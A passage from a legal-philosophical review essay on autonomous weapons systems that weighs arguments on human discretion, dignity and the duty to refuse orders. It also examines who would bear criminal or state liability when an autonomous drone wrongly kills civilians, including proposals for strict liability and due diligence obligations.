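- A weapon could freeze when a situation gets complicated, but recognising that a situation is complicated also takes discretion.
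- Nobody can recall a bullet either, but too little time passes between the shot and the impact for circumstances to change.
- A landmine also binds discretion, which may be what is wrong with landmines.

Lieblich's reply about the commander who launches the weapon is weaker. Lieblich argues that the commander's discretion doesn't cover the attack if the commander can't predict what the weapon will do, and that a weapon the commander can predict exactly is too simple to satisfy IHL. But Phalanx is simple and predictable, and the officer who switches it on at sea supplies the judgment it lacks. Lieblich could reply that Phalanx shoots at missiles, and that the conclusion covers only decisions affecting human lives. Yet an officer might also supply the judgment for a weapon that attacks crewed tanks in an empty desert. Lieblich responds that such clean battlefields are rare, and that even there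 someone has to judge whether an enemy soldier is already out of the fight.

### Machines that learn or reason

Lieblich limits the argument to machines incapable of human-like "metacognition", the ability to think about one's own thinking. Heller quotes a similar condition from the chapter, that a machine does not truly deliberate if it can't change its algorithms through something like human learning.

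In 2016 this condition hardly seemed to matter. Since then, AI models have become able to work through unfamiliar problems step by step and correct some of their own mistakes. A weapon carrying such a model might detect that the men beside the truck were loading rakes rather than the shells its mission concerned. Such reasoning is hard to describe as a fixed rule in the housing officer's sense.

Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that people determined the model's training before the launch, but the same is true of the soldier's training. Or they could insist that only human beings have "true" discretion, as Lieblich does at the end of the talk. If no improvement in the machine could give it such discretion, their argument rests on a special status for humans, and Lieblich had set out not to rely on that alone.

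The point about commanders gets stronger, however, because the more freely a weapon reasons, the less the officer who launches it can know what it will do. The argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to launching unpredictable weapons than as a claim about what machines can't do.

### Orders and the duty to refuse

In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon* (*Cornell Law Review*, 2020), Bassok objects that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. Bassok follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an order is an "exclusionary reason", a reason to stop weighing other reasons. A gunner ordered to shell a crossroads, for example, is not supposed to reconsider whether to shell it. If soldiers under orders don't exercise administrative discretion either, its absence can't be what makes a machine unlawful.

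One answer is that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so they never give up their judgment entirely. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) confirms that American soldiers have this duty, but adds that they may consider only some of the legal limits on their government when they judge an order. Bassok accepts the duty but argues that it depends on emotion rather than administrative reasoning.

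*Missing in Action* (Bassok 2016), an earlier chapter, illustrates the difference. Between 2002 and 2005, Israeli soldiers could send a Palestinian resident to a neighbour's house to tell a suspected terrorist inside to come out. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved the practice, so a soldier who reasoned about its legality would have obeyed, while one who felt revulsion at endangering a bystander might have refused. Israel's Supreme Court later ruled the practice illegal.

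A machine feels no revulsion, but it might be able to refuse an order for other reasons. Grimal and Pollard take this possibility seriously in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. Revulsion was not much of a safeguard, however, since the Israeli army used the procedure hundreds of times before the court stopped it.

Corn's chapter suggests a better answer to Bassok. Under the American doctrine of "mission command", officers explain what they want to achieve and leave much of the method to their subordinates. A soldier ordered to destroy a truckload of shells who finds a truckload of rakes instead can hold fire without disobeying anyone. So soldiers often exercise discretion under orders, even if the gunner at the crossroads has very little. Corn thinks commanders may hesitate to use autonomous weapons for this reason.

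### The freedom to hold fire

Now suppose the truck does hold shells, and has stopped on an empty road with a young conscript asleep in the cab. The law permits an enemy soldier to attack the truck but doesn't require it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base their argument in *Programmed to Obey* on that freedom. They accept that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law, but object that such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. They regard the human freedom to hold fire as part of human dignity and of the humanitarian purpose behind IHL. They find some support for requiring meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law.

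Better software doesn't refute this argument, which gives it an advantage over most others in the debate. Engineers could program some restraint, and Corn suggests that a weapon should be able to offer enemies a chance to surrender when the mission allows. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that a programmed offer is still a rule, and that nobody has chosen to spare this driver. But the driver might prefer a dependable rule to the chance of meeting a merciful soldier, since the next soldier might be vengeful. The value of soldiers' freedom to show mercy depends partly on how they use it.

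### Dignity and the wider consequences

Christof Heyns makes the book's best-known appeal to dignity. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns writes that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He argues that a human being should make that decision afresh each time.

Heller replies that Heyns mistakes the machine for a decision-maker, when the people who choose what kinds of target it will attack have already decided to kill. Armed forces have also long attacked targets that nobody picked out individually. Since the early 1960s, helicopter crews have been able to launch the Mark 46 torpedo, which then seeks out any submarine within range. Lieblich and Benvenisti agree with Heller that the machine doesn't really decide, but they draw the opposite conclusion, because if people chose only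 a category of target, nobody considered the particular person who died.

Heller also doubts that human killers give their victims the respect Heyns has in mind, and quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant".

In his chapter, Dieter Birnbacher asks whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity at all. Heller cites the chapter to support the view that a common objection, that it is wrong to kill without risking one's own life, is really an objection to modern warfare. Lieblich and Benvenisti say the objection applies equally to cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing. Any argument from dignity therefore has to rest on something wrong with autonomous weapons that isn't equally wrong with bombers. Heyns's demand for a fresh decision each time comes closest to meeting this requirement, though the Mark 46 is a problem for it too.

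Guglielmo Tamburrini seeks a stronger basis for a ban by moving, in the words of the chapter's title, "from deontological to wide consequentialist reasons", that is, from objections to the act of killing by machine to objections based on its effects. A narrow assessment of effects considers only who dies in an attack, and Tamburrini and Daniele Amoroso acknowledged in 2017 that an accurate machine may well be preferable on that basis. A wide assessment also includes effects beyond the battlefield, such as whether the weapons make wars more likely.

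Heller rejects nearly every other objection to autonomous weapons, but finds the most persuasive one to be that democracies may go to war more readily if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. Heller adds that a fall in civilian deaths could have the same effect, but notes that most weapons of the past century have made war easier in this way. This objection doesn't make an autonomous weapon unlawful under IHL, which regulates how armies fight and not whether they go to war. But governments can ban a weapon without first deciding that it is already illegal.

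## Who answers for unlawful harm

An army can test and review a weapon properly and still kill the wrong people with it. In a paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting, Geiß describes a commander who deploys a tested and authorised autonomous weapon, which then unexpectedly violates the law of war on a confusing battlefield. Nothing suggests that the commander intended the violation or was negligent.

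Suppose an autonomous drone that searches for ammunition trucks finds one, already emptied of shells, beside a village market. Its software mistakes rakes for rifles, and the strike kills nine villagers. Critics say that nobody would answer for such deaths, and they call this an accountability gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow framed the argument as a dilemma in 2007. Nobody can punish a machine. The army could blame the officer who launched the drone, but the officer would then be answering for something outside their control. So using the weapon is unfair either to its victims or to the officer.

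Geiß accepts that most liability depends on control and foresight, and that autonomy reduces both. But he thinks governments can close the resulting gap by clarifying and adding to the law, and that this is easier for the liability of states than of individuals. He rejects holding the robot itself accountable.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A programmer who deliberately trained the drone to attack markets would be a war criminal, and so would an officer who launched it knowing what it would do. The nine deaths are a harder case because nobody had such intent or knowledge. Crootof (2016) points out in *War torts* that war crimes must be "willful", which means intentional or, for some violations, reckless. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and concludes that nobody could or should then be criminally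 liable.

The International Criminal Court's statute sets an even stricter test for the crime of attacking civilians, since the accused must have intentionally directed the attack against them. The commander in Geiß's case directed the attack against ammunition trucks. Even foreseeable harm may go unpunished if no identifiable person had the required intent, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), which draws on work by the lawyer Marta Bo.

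But an acquittal doesn't by itself prove that there is a gap. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) defines a gap as a case where a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If a careful soldier could also have mistaken the rakes for rifles, the nine deaths are a tragic accident. There is a gap only if the soldier would have been at fault, for example for firing without a second look. Autonomous weapons could still make gaps more common, because software would make some of the mistakes that soldiers now make, and software can't be careless.

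### Jain's forms of liability

Neha Jain looks for existing legal doctrines that might apply to the people behind the weapon. She describes an AWS as partly a weapon and partly a combatant, and quotes Heyns's list of those who might answer for it: programmers, people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. In the next chapter, Liu aims to distinguish "two types of responsibility issues" that the weapons raise.

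Danaher (2017) describes Jain's argument in detail in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. Jain distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A *strongly* autonomous robot would act for its own reasons, in light of its own experience. An *emergently* autonomous robot, such as the drone at the market, relies on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning, so even its makers may not foresee what it does.

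The doctrine of innocent agency gives the law a model for dealing with strongly autonomous robots. In Danaher's example, a woman mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats the mother as the killer. Civil-law countries have a related doctrine, perpetration through another person, which covers someone who dominates another's will by coercion, by exploiting a mistake or by controlling an organisation. The International Criminal Court's statute also includes this doctrine.

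Either doctrine would cover a commander who used a robot to murder civilians, but both require that the person behind the act intended the crime or knew it would happen. According to Justice in Conflict, the lawyer Paola Gaeta would adapt the doctrine of perpetration through another to autonomous weapons by treating them as "unwitting intermediaries". Courts would also have to relax the requirement of intent or knowledge before this approach could apply to the commander in Geiß's case.

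Command responsibility already has a lower standard. A military commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander *should* have known about and failed to prevent or punish, provided the commander had effective control over them at the time. But the doctrine assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. Geiß notes that intent and negligence are human mental states, which a robot lacks by definition. Read strictly, the doctrine therefore doesn't make a commander liable for what a robot does, because the robot has committed no crime.

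Legislators could solve this by creating a new offence of recklessly or negligently deploying an autonomous weapon, but they would have to decide what the commander must have foreseen. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Danaher explains that lawyers disagree about who decides whether a risk is substantial, and soldiers may tolerate risks that would horrify a civilian judge. Lawyers also disagree about how specific the foreseen risk must be. Almost every commander in a populated area could be convicted if it is enough to know that civilians might die, but hardly any could be if they must have foreseen that the software would confuse farm tools with rifles.

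Negligence raises a similar problem, because it depends on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, and nobody has much experience with these weapons. That would change with use. If an army reports that its weapon mistakenly struck a truckload of rakes, the next commander has less excuse for not foreseeing a similar mistake. Danaher adds that a very low standard for liability could discourage armies from using the weapons, which campaigners against them would welcome but others would regret if the weapons can save lives.

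Jain concludes that no single account of responsibility covers everyone involved, and proposes overlapping criminal and civil responsibility. This helps when several people were each somewhat careless. In Geiß's case everyone was careful, so there is no carelessness to hold them responsible for. Civil liability is more promising here, because it can compensate the villagers' families without convicting anyone of a crime.

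### The official who approved the weapon

Corn would shift criminal liability from the commander in the field to the official who approved the weapon, and calls this "procurement responsibility". It extends the "should have known" form of command responsibility, which goes back to the US Supreme Court's decision in the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita after the Second World War. The threat of punishment gives commanders a personal reason to keep their soldiers within the law, and Corn wants whoever decided the weapon was ready to face the same threat.

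Under Corn's proposal, the official who approved a weapon is liable if the weapon violates the law of war and the review process was objectively inadequate to ensure compliance. Corn wants that official to be a senior decision-maker, not a technician or legal adviser.

Corn acknowledges that the main obstacle is the doctrine of command responsibility itself, which requires authority over the people who commit the crimes, because a procurement official rarely commands anyone. Corn replies that the doctrine is really justified by a culpable failure to prevent foreseeable violations, which an official can commit as easily as a general. That is a good reason for a legislature to change the law, but until it does, a court could hardly convict someone on that basis. Danaher reports that the superior's control must also coincide with the subordinates' actions, and the official may have retired years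 before the drone reaches the market. Governments would also have to prosecute their own senior officials for decisions the governments had wanted.

In Geiß's case the official would also go free, because the testing was thorough. But the prospect of a trial would encourage officials to ask what counts as thorough testing, and whether anyone had tested how the software responds to villagers loading tools.

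### Control over a risk

Himmelreich argues that commanders are *morally* responsible for more than Sparrow allows. In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow would say that the commander had no control over the bombing. Himmelreich answers with a definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that:

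1. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them

The nine villagers' deaths fail the first condition, because on another day the drone might have identified the rakes correctly. If the outcome is instead some risk of a mistaken strike, it follows whenever the commander launches the drone near the villagers, and it doesn't follow if the drone stays on the ground. The commander therefore controls the risk, and Himmelreich thinks this is enough to ground at least part of the responsibility.

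A defender of Sparrow could reply that the critics want to know who is responsible for nine deaths, and that controlling whether people run a risk is less than controlling whether they die. The definition also covers ordinary cases. An officer who sends a supply truck down an icy road controls the risk of a crash in the same sense, but nobody thinks of that officer as a killer. Himmelreich deliberately sets aside what the commander knew, which in Geiß's case was that the weapon had passed its tests.

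Himmelreich's conclusion is more modest than it first appears, which makes it more plausible. Responsibility may mean only that the commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, and the argument applies only to commanders who had a real choice about using the weapon. It usefully shows that someone owes the villagers an answer, but it doesn't help a prosecutor build a case.

### When the state is liable

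The families may care less about a trial than about an admission and some money, which they would seek from the state. Human Rights Watch (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, details the obstacles to holding anyone responsible but concedes that one could assign responsibility to the user state "relatively easily". That is only partly right. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, and the second condition is harder to meet.

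Geiß considers attribution simple. The commander is a member of the armed forces and so an organ of the state. Once the commander decides to deploy the drone, everything it does is attributable to that state, however autonomous it is. A few scholars disagree when nobody directly controls the machine. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) agrees with Geiß about today's weapons, because a commander always has to authorise their use. For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation, Pacholska suggests treating the machine itself as a state agent, much like a soldier.

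To establish a breach, the families must show which rule the state violated. Geiß explains that a state can breach some rules of IHL without fault, while others require intent, recklessness or negligence. Lawyers have not settled which rules require fault. If the rule of distinction does not, the state breached it by attacking a civilian truck. If it does, the state may not have breached it, because the commander was not at fault and the drone cannot be.

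Pacholska argues that artificial intelligence didn't create this difficulty. IHL has never been clear about honest mistakes, and a pilot who took the rakes for rifles would raise the same question. This seems correct as a matter of law, but the available evidence differs. A court can ask the pilot what the people by the truck looked like and judge whether the mistake was reasonable. But Geiß warns that it may be hard to prove what went wrong with a complex autonomous system.

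The state might also call the strike a malfunction. Pacholska notes that international law usually excuses a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control, but that the state could be responsible under Article 36 for a design flaw that reviewers overlooked. The drone's error looks more like a design flaw, because every part worked as designed.

The same questions arise for military software that doesn't fire weapons. Boutin, in *State Responsibility in relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons, with little attention to other military uses. If a program recommends striking the truck and an officer approves, attribution is even simpler, but the state can still plead an honest mistake.

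### Geiß's two remedies

Geiß starts from the principle that a state that benefits from a high-risk technology should answer for it when that risk leads to harm. He rejects both a ban and the view that whatever risk remains after a weapons review is acceptable. One remedy is to no longer require victims to prove fault. Under *strict* liability, the state pays whether or not anyone was at fault, while under *presumed* liability it pays unless it can show that nobody was.

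Geiß takes the precedent from space law, citing the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Space Liability Convention of 1972. Under the 1972 convention, a state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if the state was careful. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Geiß also mentions Volvo's pledge to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology.

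Presumed liability would solve the problem of proof, because the army, which has the test results and the drone's records, would have to prove that it had been careful. But an army that had been careful could prove it and owe the families nothing, so only strict liability would cover Geiß's own case.

Geiß admits that strict liability needs more thought before states apply it to war, where weapons are meant to cause damage. A satellite that lands on a village has gone wrong, but if the truck had held shells, the strike that killed two shoppers might have been lawful under the rule of proportionality. A state that paid for every civilian death would also be paying for lawful attacks, which few governments would accept. If it paid only for unlawful attacks, the families would again have to prove a breach. States could instead agree that attacking a civilian object by mistake always triggers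 payment, even if it breaches no rule. The space convention offers some support for treating civilians separately, since it requires proof of fault when one state's satellite damages another's in orbit, where both owners chose to be.

The other remedy concerns what the state did before the attack. Geiß derives a due diligence obligation from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to ensure respect for the law. A state would breach it by failing to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, so nobody would need to reconstruct the drone's error to prove a breach. The steps might include automatic deactivation, real-time monitoring, and cautious programming that makes a weapon "double-check" or "shoot second". The obligation would become stricter as the danger rose, requiring few steps for a robot in a closed area with no people and a great many for one in a crowded city.

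For the drone at the market, the obligations would be demanding, and an army that had skipped the double-check would be responsible. But due diligence means doing what a reasonable actor would do, and Geiß points out that nobody yet knows what is reasonable with such new technology. Until states spell out the required steps, the obligations are, in his words, "empty shells". Even then, an army that took every required step would not have breached them, so the families would again depend on strict liability. Geiß therefore recommends combining due diligence obligations with strict liability.

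### Rules for the years before launch

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, explain why lawyers had written so little about those steps. Much of the debate was about an imagined perfect machine that could find targets and obey all of IHL. A lawyer can only say of such a machine, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …" The more urgent question is whether international law sets any standards for how states design, test, verify and authorise the weapon.

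In the market case, a court could then ask whether the army had met a particular standard, such as trials in villages as well as on open roads, rather than whether the weapon was "thoroughly tested". Corn's officials would also get a fairer trial, because they would know beforehand what the law expected of them. Critics could object that a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date, and that an army might satisfy the list while ignoring a danger that isn't on it.

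In *Judgment, liability and the risks of riskless warfare*, Kalmanovitz (2016) accepts that designers, testers and commanders of autonomous weapons could fairly be held liable for wrongful harm, even in criminal courts, but worries that governments have little reason to hold them liable. When a powerful state uses these weapons against a weak enemy abroad, its own soldiers are safe, and most of the people at risk are foreign civilians. Their deaths do the government little political harm at home, so it has few incentives to pay for extra tests or to prosecute officials who skip them.

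This seems a more serious problem than the missing doctrine, because governments could write the doctrine if they wanted to. The problem isn't unique to autonomous weapons, though. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes how artillery, strategic bombing and then precision weapons each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. It argues that AI speeds this up without changing the moral structure. Kalmanovitz recommends defining who is liable within the industry and bureaucracy behind the weapons, but suspects that public scrutiny may be the only effective pressure.

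The public can scrutinise autonomous weapons only if it has information about them. Knuckey (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency*, asks how anyone outside a government would know that it had developed autonomous targeting, or whether its weapons complied with the law. Knuckey distinguishes what information a state might share, with whom, and why, and argues that states should discuss transparency now, without waiting for agreement on substantive issues.

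In the market case, an outsider would want the test results, the limits of the mission and a record of how the software classified the people around the truck. Armies have a reason to refuse this information, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises trucks can disguise them. Knuckey's distinctions help answer this objection, because a state could show a confidential inspector what it would never publish. Without such an arrangement, investigators have to work from wreckage, as they did with the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

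Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque military AI undermines victims' right to a remedy, because they can't establish who the perpetrator was or how the decision to kill came about. Under strict liability, the villagers' families wouldn't have to establish either, but they would still need to know whose drone it was.

### Accountability in the UN texts

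The CCW states have repeatedly endorsed accountability in general terms. In their 2019 guiding principles, they kept the 2018 principle of human responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and added that weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. In its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, the expert group added that every internationally wrongful act by a state involving these weapons "entails international responsibility of that state".

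This language rules out blaming the robot and makes it harder for a government to argue that an autonomous weapon's acts are not its own. It doesn't resolve the case Geiß describes, where the chain of command is intact and the open question is whether the act was wrongful. SIPRI (2022) observed that nobody disputed human responsibility, but the policy debate had paid little attention to how it would work in practice.

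The states that agreed in November 2026 to draft an instrument could use it to answer the question, either by accepting liability without fault or by listing the precautions that due diligence requires. The list looks easier to negotiate because armies already have reasons to want monitoring and a way to switch a weapon off. Strict liability would commit them to paying for accidents even when they had done everything to avoid them.
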